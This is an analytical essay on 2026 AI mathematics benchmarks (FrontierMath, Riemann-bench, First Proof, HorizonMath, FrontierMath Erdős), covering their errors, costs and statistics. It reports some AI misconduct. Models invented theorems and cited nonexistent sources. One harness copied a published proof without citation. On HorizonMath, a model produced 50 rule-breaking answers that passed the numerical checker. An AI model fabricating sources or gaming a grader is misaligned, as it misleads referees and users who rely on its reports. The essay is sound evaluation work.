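Second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems had suggested that about 1 in 20 contained an error. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and by the time Epoch AI released the new version on 12 June, the share with errors had reached 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven.

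Some errors had made models' scores too low. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a faulty grader had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. In one of the public problems, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but the author had meant to ask a different one. The June corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

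The 38% score from March and the 88% score from June are therefore on different scales, but we can roughly bound how much of the gap the revision could explain. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 old problems. If all 18 survived the revision, its score would rise to 44%, because the new set has only 41 problems. If it also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 30 out of 41, or 73%. Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41, so the models did improve, but the gap between the two published scores doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

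Testing conditions also differed between scores. Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, after it had tested o4-mini. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual software kept timing out.

The errors may also have distorted forecasts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, pooled runs from many models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that this share would level off below 70% even with repeated runs of all those models. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, they account for some of that apparent limit on the models.

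### Riemann-bench and the one-hour limit

Riemann-bench, from the data company Surge AI, has 25 problems, all private. Professors, graduate students and former olympiad medallists with PhDs took them from their own research, where a problem often took them weeks. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before Surge AI accepted it. In *Riemann-bench* (April 2026), Garre, Knutsen and colleagues reported running each of seven models 100 times on every problem, with Python and web search available. No model averaged more than 6%, and they concluded that research-level mathematics remained substantially beyond current systems.

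An average of 6% could mean very different things. A model might have a 6% chance on each problem, or it might always solve one, solve another half the time and never solve the other 23. Garre and colleagues give a formula that would separate the two cases. If *c* of *n* attempts at a problem succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

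where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With ten attempts per problem, the first model's score would rise to about 48% and the second's only to 8%. The published results cover single attempts, so they fit either description.

Scores on Surge AI's *Riemann-bench* have since risen a lot. Its leaderboard, which includes models from autumn 2026, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.4%, GPT-6 Astra at 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 69.6%. Newer models account for only part of the rise, because the models in the original paper also score much higher now than they did then.

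| Model | Score in the paper | Score on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8% |

In a note to its article on the benchmark, Surge AI explains that its earlier, lower scores came from runs that stopped after an hour on each problem. It has since removed the limit and tested the models when the services that run them were more stable. GPT-5.2 went from joint last in the paper to first among these six. The original scores largely reflected how the models were tested, so they did not support the conclusion that research-level problems were out of reach. A model that scores low on an exam under one set of conditions may score far higher under another.

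Small differences at the top of the leaderboard also mean little. Every score is a multiple of 0.8 percentage points, which suggests that Surge AI now gives each model five attempts at each problem instead of 100. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-6 Astra by three successful attempts out of 125.

### What a correct answer leaves out

A sample problem from Riemann-bench turns research on modules into an exam question. Modules are algebraic structures that generalise vector spaces, and the ones in this problem are built from infinite series whose exponents can be any real numbers. A mathematician studying them would want a classification, a description of every type that can occur. The exam question is only how many types satisfy three conditions, because a program can mark a numerical answer.

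An expert estimated the problem would take 40 to 50 hours. One model invented a theorem, cited a nonexistent source and gave the wrong answer, 2²⁹⁹. If the invented theorem had happened to produce the right number, the model would have received full marks.

Right answers can also come from wrong theories in much simpler mathematics. If every pair of points marked on a circle is joined by a straight line, one, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Someone who guesses that the number doubles with each added point will correctly answer an exam question about five points, but six points give at most 31 regions. Requiring a proof of the guess would expose the mistake.

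FrontierMath's reviewers try to exclude questions that allow such guesses, with partial success. Epoch AI reported that the mathematician Jay Pantone judged the models' solutions to both of his Tier 4 problems valid, but found that they relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Finding that preprint would be useful in real research, but the problem was easier than its author believed, so solving it is weaker evidence of original reasoning.

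Other cases favour the models. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology, and then solved a harder version that he suggested. Skipping proofs can also hurt a model. One author thinks models fail on a certain Tier 4 problem because they adopt a plausible assumption without trying to prove it, and would discover the difficulty if they tried.

Some exams avoid the problem by requiring a proof. ProofBench, a Vals AI benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, scores models on 100 private theorems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. A model earns credit only if Lean accepts its proof. But someone else has chosen the theorem and written the formal statement, so even a perfect score would not measure *k*, the number of worthwhile new questions a result raises. It would not measure *u* either, since nobody needs to build on the answers.

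Knowing that a solution exists also helps. An exam candidate can assume that the question has a definite answer and that an expert reached it in hours, days or weeks using existing methods. A researcher with an open problem may be trying to prove something false, or something that needs a method nobody has invented, and has to decide whether another month of work is worthwhile. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 but solved only 3% of the open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom set it. That gap has more than one cause, because open problems are also what remains after people have solved the easier ones.

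### Whether the scores gave early warning

Garre and colleagues accept that problems with known solutions are only an intermediate test, but their claim that AI must solve them reliably before it can contribute to open research seems too strong. Google DeepMind's Aletheia found its four new but minor answers to Erdős problems in December 2025, when the highest score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was 19%. It had 700 problems to try, so it could contribute without being reliable.

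Although their problems had known answers, exams such as FrontierMath gave useful warning of change before August 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. One result was that non-sofic groups exist. Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and non-sofic groups are those that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. Sol scores 83% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and Fable 5 scores 88%, so in this case models with high scores could also prove a result that had been unknown until recently.

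This is good evidence that the exam measured a relevant skill, but the two models had an advantage that Astra lacked. People gave them the problem after learning that Astra had solved it. Someone had already chosen a promising question and shown that it could be answered, which made the task more like an exam.

It is also hard to tell how much of the warning came from FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores on nominally different benchmarks rise together. One explanation is that a general ability improves all of them. Another is that companies separately collect training data for each field, in which case exam scores could keep rising without an equal gain in research. The Tier 4 scores gave mathematicians a reason to try the models on open problems, but mathematicians could not use them to predict which problems the models would solve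 or at what cost.

### When an exam runs out

A model that scores 40 out of 41 has saturated the exam, because a better model can gain at most one problem, or 2.4 percentage points. Even that last problem may not measure ability, because it could be faulty. If 1 in 20 of the revised problems still had errors, about two of the 41 would be affected. In November 2026, OpenAI did not include FrontierMath in its benchmark graphs for GPT-6.2, according to the list in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

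A score near the maximum is also less precise than it looks. If the 41 problems were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a score of 40 would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 87% to just under 100%. A user could skip checking the answers only if the rate were near the top of that range.

When an exam saturates depends on how hard its problems are. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of Tier 4 but still fails more than a quarter of the time on Riemann-bench, which also consists of research-level problems with known answers. Saturation therefore doesn't mark a threshold in research, because the same model would be above the threshold on one exam and below it on the other. Nothing in particular becomes possible in mathematics when the Tier 4 score passes 90% or reaches 100%.

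Harder exams of the same type are difficult to write. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham describes the usual benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours, better than AI can. He considers this design obsolete and argues that new benchmarks must give up at least one of these features. In mathematics, giving up easy grading means paying experts to read whole proofs, as the *First Proof* group did. Giving up the requirement that people can do the task means setting problems that nobody has solved. A program may still be able to check the answers to such problems, but no one can say beforehand how hard they are to find.

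## Unpublished research problems graded by expert referees

The First Proof project gives AI systems problems that research mathematicians have solved but not yet published, and asks other mathematicians to judge the systems' proofs. It has set ten new problems in each of three rounds, in February, June and October 2026. The February round was an informal trial without official grades. The best system solved six problems in June and nine in October.

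### The public trial in February

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University started the project because well-publicised demonstrations of AI in mathematics "did not really reflect my experience as a mathematician", according to Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). He objected that companies often recast research questions so that a program could mark the answers, and that many of the testers had a stake in the result.

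Abouzaid and colleagues tested Google's and OpenAI's models on about 20 questions from their own work and kept ten, at most one from each member of the group. Each question had a human proof of roughly five pages or less. They published the questions in early February with encrypted answers, which they unlocked on 13 February. In the week between, anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

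One problem is to determine, with proof, whether every network contains a fairly large set of points that are, in a precise sense, only weakly linked to each other. The answer is either yes or no. Another problem, which has several good answers, is to find an efficient way to analyse tables of data with missing entries and to explain why it works.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI did better with a model it was still training. The company said in one statement that five of that model's proofs were probably correct and in another that six were, and mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of the six. Together, the AI entrants solved at least six of the ten questions, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

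These totals were hard to interpret. Mathematicians discussing the submissions on a message board found some proofs nearly impossible to check, and often couldn't tell how much people had guided the AI. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts, which can raise a score substantially. A system that solves 30% of problems at each attempt would solve about 66% with three independent attempts if an expert picked out the correct ones. OpenAI's lead over the public models could therefore come from a better model, extra attempts or human judgment.

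### How the June test worked

In response, the organisers set up a nonprofit foundation and ran the next test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

Between March and May, mathematicians submitted problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system except through a service that kept no data. They also wrote down in advance what was new about each proof and how hard it had been to find. An outside expert checked each human proof.

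The contributors then tried their problems on several strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of 30 minutes. Two problems were dropped because the models found published results that more or less answered them. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set, so the set was skewed towards problems that were hard for AI at the time.

Testing ran from 28 May to 1 June. Each system received the ten problems on a computer controlled by the organisers and had 24 hours to answer them without human help. The organisers admitted only publicly available models and programs built on them.

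Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to draft, check and revise a proof. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot harness, from UCLA, both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers, so there were 39 submissions.

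Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They saw the submissions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and each submission received at least two reports. Referees gave the most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, and the editors combined the reports on each submission into one verdict. The top two ratings counted as a pass. An error counted as minor if the referees would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

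### What the systems solved

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, five of them as essentially flawless.

| System | Problems passed | Cost per problem | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $36 to $951 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 of 10 | $189 to $757 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $8 to $16 | $117 | $23 |
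| Momus | 1 of 10 | $61 to $198 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

No single system solved seven problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best system with "six or seven", presumably because ProofCouncil might have solved the problem it lost to the server errors. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems, although the harness cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil's extra computing did help, since it passed two problems that every other system failed. The Momus score is probably too low, because timeouts appear to have corrupted some of its runs.

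The referees were most impressed by ProofCouncil's solution to one of the two problems that no other system solved. The problem concerns a rod whose ends stay at zero degrees while random heating and cooling act along its length. Wherever the temperature is exactly zero, it also gets an extremely sharp upward push. The goal is to determine whether the temperature can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot, because the push is too irregular for the classical methods.

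ProofCouncil found a different proof for $313. It used a recent technique to show that the accumulated effect of the push is small enough to treat as a disturbance of the ordinary rod, then completed the proof with a classical argument. One intermediate result was stronger than the corresponding step in the human proof. All three referees rated the submission essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also produced a purportedly complete proof, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only *almost* everywhere, and the whole difficulty of the problem was in closing that gap. The editors noted that a non-expert would struggle to spot the error.

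ProofCouncil's other exclusive success was partial. Suppose that each of a company's shareholders attends a meeting independently with probability *p*. For which values of *p* is there at least a probability *p* that those present own at least a fraction *p* of the company, however the shares are divided? The problem's authors could prove this only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions, and ruled out every other value between 1/3 and 1. The referees considered this correct and new, but neither the problem's authors nor the AI fully answered the question.

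None of the systems solved a problem from Larry Guth of MIT. The problem concerns deforming one four-dimensional box onto another without increasing the area of any surface inside the first. If the first box is much thinner than the second, Guth's theorem requires the first to be large enough in one of two other measures. ProofCouncil made some progress and labeled its proof incomplete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made up a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer from it.

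Guth estimated that he spent a third of his working time on the problem for about two weeks. Two other mathematicians spent four to five months on a larger project that produced another of the problems, about lattices built from tree-shaped networks. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that one for $11. The time a problem takes people is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI system can solve it.

### How uncertain seven out of ten is

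The June test fixed most of the problems from February. The solutions were unpublished, so models could not have memorised them. The organisers ran each system once and published every result, so no company could report only its successes. Nobody could steer a system towards an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the foundation unrestricted donations, but the referees did not know which system had written which proof.

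The small number of problems remains a serious limitation. If a system solves seven out of ten problems drawn at random from a large pool, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, at the 95% confidence level. Estimating the rate to within about ten percentage points either way would take roughly 80 problems, or about 240 referees at three per problem. Each new system tested would also need experts to read a fresh set of proofs.

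Even a precise figure would apply only to similar problems. The June problems all had short proofs and had all resisted earlier models, so they were not a random sample of mathematical research. The rule against unreleased models could also have excluded the most capable systems. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* noted that Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos did not take part. Scientific American reported that the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models in February.

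Referees sometimes disagreed, but most of the disagreements the editors describe would not have changed a pass into a fail. For example, the referees debated whether to reject one submission or ask for major revisions. Errors that every referee missed are a bigger concern. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI checker that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all of which had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. The referees may have missed similar errors in their two-day meeting.

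IMProofBench also relies on experts to check research-level proofs, but it keeps its problems private, so testers can reuse them on new models but outsiders cannot inspect them as they can First Proof's. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes Benchmarks in Leipzig, a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. Each question has a single definite answer, so the test needs no referees, but like FrontierMath it does not check the argument behind the answer.

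AI graders would be cheaper, and researchers are testing them. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) compares human verdicts on submitted proofs with those of several AI models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues give a reason for caution in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). In one version of their harness, the AI workers reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected only three of 831. A fresh AI reviewer then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. It also found a flaw that removed one problem from the list of those solved. Self-review had clearly let mistakes through, although 20 in 206 is not an error rate because the sample was not random.

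### The October test

For its next batch, First Proof raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to *Third Batch* (2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct if its average was at least 0.5. A system that declined to answer scored zero, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer.

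ProofCouncil, a harness now running mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. It missed three that ProofCouncil solved, but solved the one that ProofCouncil missed.

First Proof (2026) describes this as an improvement of two problems each over June. For ProofCouncil, that is right only if one counts the problem it lost to server errors as a pass, since it had officially passed six. The improvement could also easily be due to chance. A system with a fixed 60% chance of solving each problem would see its scores on two sets of ten differ by two or more about half the time. The fall in cost is clearer. OpenAI's model cost $117 for ten problems in June and less than a third of that in October, even though the new problems allowed longer proofs.

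Extra software did not always help. MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved four problems, three fewer than Astra alone. Siege, an Anthropic workflow for Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. A reader would have to check 1.7 of Siege's proofs for each correct one, compared with 1.4 for Astra, which answered every problem. The difference means little with so few problems, but there is no sign that Siege could identify its correct proofs. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run and solved nothing.

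Jiang and colleagues later ran their own harness, without web access, on the October problems. Its AI verifier accepted proofs of nine, the same nine ProofCouncil had solved. The match is encouraging, but no expert has graded those proofs. A fourth First Proof batch is due in January 2027.

### Whether a journal would accept the proofs

A proof could pass in June without being ready to publish. The organisers told referees to give any correct, comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The referees agreed that one passing proof was correct but fell below publication standards.

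The clearest case concerns Möbius bands, the loops made by joining the ends of a paper strip after a half twist. Richard Schwartz had already proved that such a band, if it doesn't pass through itself, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he posed a related problem about triangles that change shape, so that nobody could just quote his theorem. Three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line and kept his labels, but never cited it. A journal would probably have immediately rejected the same submission from a person.

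The adaptation still took mathematical skill, though Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could do it fairly quickly. He had said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own, but none of the three met that standard.

The score of nine out of ten measures only correctness. The June referees shared Tao's complaint that AI proofs dwell on routine steps and hurry past the hard ones. In October, only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

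Journals also select results for importance, which First Proof does not. Several of the June problems are parts of forthcoming papers. The people who wrote the shareholder problem described their main observation as closer to "a nice note" than a breakthrough, and those who wrote another called theirs an interesting technical proposition.

### Which threshold the results bear on

First Proof provides unusually clean evidence about whether AI can solve a publishable open problem unaided. The literature contained no solution to any of the ten June problems, and the systems had no mathematical guidance. ProofCouncil's proof for the heated rod problem comes closest to the threshold, because it was correct and new and the problem's authors plan to publish their own solution. However, people already knew that the problem had a short solution, as with an exam question.

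AI is also probably cheaper than an expert for problems that would take a mathematician two weeks and that an expert has already stated precisely. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.60 per problem in October and solved 70% of them, so nearly all the cost of using it would come from checking its proofs. If a problem would take a mathematician two weeks, or 80 hours, delegating it saves time as long as checking a proof takes less than 0.7 × 80 = 56 hours. The October referees met for two days and had proofs from several systems to read. Even if three of them had spent both eight-hour days on a single submission, they would have used only 48 hours in total.

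These tests cannot measure whether AI is more *reliable* than experts. Mathematicians submitted only problems they had solved, so their success rate is automatically 100%.

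## Fixed sets of open problems attempted under a fixed budget

To measure how often AI solves open problems, researchers have to fix a list in advance, give every system the same limits and count the failures, which company announcements usually leave out, as Tao complained. Several groups ran such tests in 2026. The main difficulty is grading, because nobody has a correct answer to compare with.

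### Objects that a program can check

Some open problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid of the digits 0 to 9 in which each digit appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces all 100 ordered pairs of digits. Mathematicians do not know whether three Latin squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to one another. If an AI system produced three, a short program could check them almost instantly.

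The Latin squares problem is one of 113 in HorizonMath, a benchmark that Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) built from the research literature and describe in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. Ten have known solutions and serve as a calibration set. Others require an object that beats a published record, and the largest group requires an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate.

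GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%). Seven of the 13 were calibration problems, so it solved 6 of the 103 unsolved problems, or about 6%. GPT-5.4 Pro found three of the same six solutions. One of the solutions is a formula for an integral from a physics paper, and it matches the integral to 140 digits.

Agreement to many digits is strong evidence that a formula is exact, but it isn't proof. Checking only the digits also allows cheating, because a program that calculates the integral numerically will produce the right digits without any formula. Wang and colleagues therefore use a second AI model to reject answers that break the rules. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it gave 10 acceptable answers and 50 that passed the numerical check but broke the rules, so without the second model it would have scored 60 out of 113.

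Each of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has its own checking program. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, some of these programs accept strong evidence in place of proof. For example, a method that quickly factors very large numbers would almost certainly be a breakthrough, even if nobody had proved that it always works.

These checking programs are hard to get right. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers might not recognise a correct solution, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. In September it removed another because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough for the checker existed. This type of test can confirm that an object works but not that none exists, so some of the tasks may be impossible. Adamczewski and Bloom report Epoch AI's estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems are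 impossible, which means the highest achievable score could be as low as 60%.

In July, Epoch AI also removed the first problem that AI had solved, judging it not notable enough. The mathematician Will Brian had posed the problem with Paul Larson in 2019 and tried it several times since. He planned to publish the solution, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Removing the problem may have been right, but scores will be biased downwards if problems get this scrutiny mainly after AI has solved them.

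The collection is more useful as a record of achievements than as a measure of success rates. In June, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. It also changed how it assigns credit. It first attributed a solution about the Mathieu group M₂₃ to people, because its authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone.

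### Formal proofs and disproofs

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to check. OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős state each conjecture in Lean and accept either a proof or a disproof, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. The only impossible tasks would be statements that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor refute.

An AI system could try to cheat here too, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. FrontierMath Erdős uses Comparator, which compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, checks the axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. *OEIS Open* originally used a different checker. Switching to Comparator lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score only from 147 to 144, and mainly because of an unusual defect in five of the formal statements.

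A more serious weakness is that the system must both find an argument and write it in Lean, where it cannot cite a theorem that is missing from Mathlib. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model that found a similar argument during a test could run out of money long before it finished the Lean proof.

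The grading is also all or nothing. Suppose a system showed that a conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers *n* with 3*n* + 1. The system would score zero, even though mathematicians would value the result for explaining why the first conjecture is so hard.

Errors in the formal statements can raise scores. Adamczewski, who built OEIS Open, expects that some of its statements don't match the original conjectures and that the faulty ones are easier to solve. Google DeepMind had earlier reviewed 44 of the statements after its system solved them, and found no such errors. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated into Lean.

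### Sixty-eight Erdős conjectures

Bloom had criticised using his whole database as a benchmark, because its problems vary hugely in difficulty and importance. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked what he considered the most difficult and interesting of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre.

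The 68 conjectures come from 65 problems. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the list has a separate conjecture for each number. Bloom's tastes also shaped the list, which includes seven problems about Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which different pairs have different sums.

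Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. They had Lean, Python, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers up to 2022, but no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

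Astra's two solutions out of 68 problems give a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 10%. Each score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra was better. If each of the two solutions had been equally likely to come from any of the five models, Astra would still have had a 1 in 25 chance of finding both.

Additional attempts provide much stronger evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on the same conjectures, sometimes with larger budgets or a different setup. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, always for less than $300. The other models had made eight attempts in total at these two problems, and all failed.

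The extra attempts also solved three more problems, for a total of five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. It could solve two conjectures almost every time, three some of the time and the rest rarely or never, so a score of 3% doesn't mean that each conjecture had a 3% chance of being solved.

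On a first reading, Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 and three among its four proofs of problem 126. Such variety would be surprising if Astra had memorised a proof from an obscure paper.

### A short proof of a conjecture from 1962

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, concerns networks of points joined by lines. A tree is a connected network with no loops. The conjecture is that every network on *n* points with more than (*k* − 2) × *n*/2 lines contains every tree on *k* points.

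For six points and trees of four points, the formula gives six lines. Two separate triangles have six lines but contain no four-point tree, because each triangle has only three points. Any network with six points and seven lines contains every four-point tree.

Astra proved the general statement by counting the same thing in two ways.

1. Put the *n* points in some order, then pick a later point that is joined to the first. Count all the ways of doing this.
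2. Each line contributes 2 × (*n* − 1)! ways, because either of its ends can come first and the other *n* − 1 points can follow in any order. If the network has *m* lines, the total is 2*m* × (*n* − 1)!.
3. Now choose a tree on *k* points. An argument that builds up the tree step by step shows that, if the network doesn't contain it, the total is at most (*k* − 2) × *n*!.
4. Comparing the two gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2) × *n*/2. A network with more lines must therefore contain the tree.

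Bloom called the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Mathematicians had proved many special cases since 1962 but missed this argument. Astra found it in only one of three attempts, after 20 hours. Problem 571 concerns how many lines a network can have while avoiding a given pattern. Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five and expects that mathematicians will need some time to understand it and relate it to earlier work.

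### How the score depends on the budget

The main run also produced a disproof of problem 1, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score because it cost $405. The problem, which Erdős posed in 1931, is to find a set of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum and the largest number is as small as possible. Repeated doubling gives sets whose subsets all have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works and has a smaller maximum.

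With doubling, the largest number is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had reduced it to about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed percentage. Astra proved that it can fall below any percentage if *n* is large enough. The proof doesn't show how large *n* has to be, though Bloom thinks a little more work could probably determine that.

The $405 attempt exceeded the limit because the test software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, as OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and counted only solutions under $300.

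In that run, Astra would have scored 1.5% with a limit of $225 and 4.4% with a limit of $450. A price cut of 26% would have raised the score from two problems to three with no change in the model. These figures are approximate because the running total of spending shown to Astra was wrong. It showed only about $160 after $300 of real spending, so Astra may have worked less urgently than it would have with the correct total.

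The benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom lists 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) as solved by people and AI systems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The 25% combines many efforts with no common spending limit, so it isn't comparable with Astra's 3%.

Once the new solutions enter training data, it will be harder to compare future models with these five. Testers can then drop the 17 solved problems and score each model on the other 51. But all five of Astra's solutions are among the 17, so every model in the September test would score zero on the reduced set.

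### What a solution costs

The cost of a solution can be calculated by counting only the attempt that succeeded or by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The two figures are very different, and only the second estimates what someone would pay for a solution without knowing in advance which problems AI can solve.

By the second method, the main run of FrontierMath Erdős cost about $10,000 per solution. With so few solutions, the true average could be from about $3,000 to more than $30,000. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, at about $44,000 each. Most of that money went on the extra attempts, which added three solutions at roughly $67,000 each.

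The same gap appears in other tests.

| Test and system | Average cost of a successful attempt | Cost per solution, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, main run | $233 | About $10,000 |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | $10 | Up to about $127 |
| HorizonMath, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18,400 tokens | 322,000 tokens |

The $127 for OEIS Open is calculated as if every failed attempt reached its $50 limit, and most of them probably did. On HorizonMath, failed attempts were more common than successful ones, and each cost more because it used about twice as many tokens.

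OpenAI's figure for its ten results in August belongs in the first column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra*, the tokens for the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices, or about $200 per solution. That is close to what Astra's two successes cost in the main run of FrontierMath Erdős. But the $2,000 excludes OpenAI's failed attempts at other major problems.

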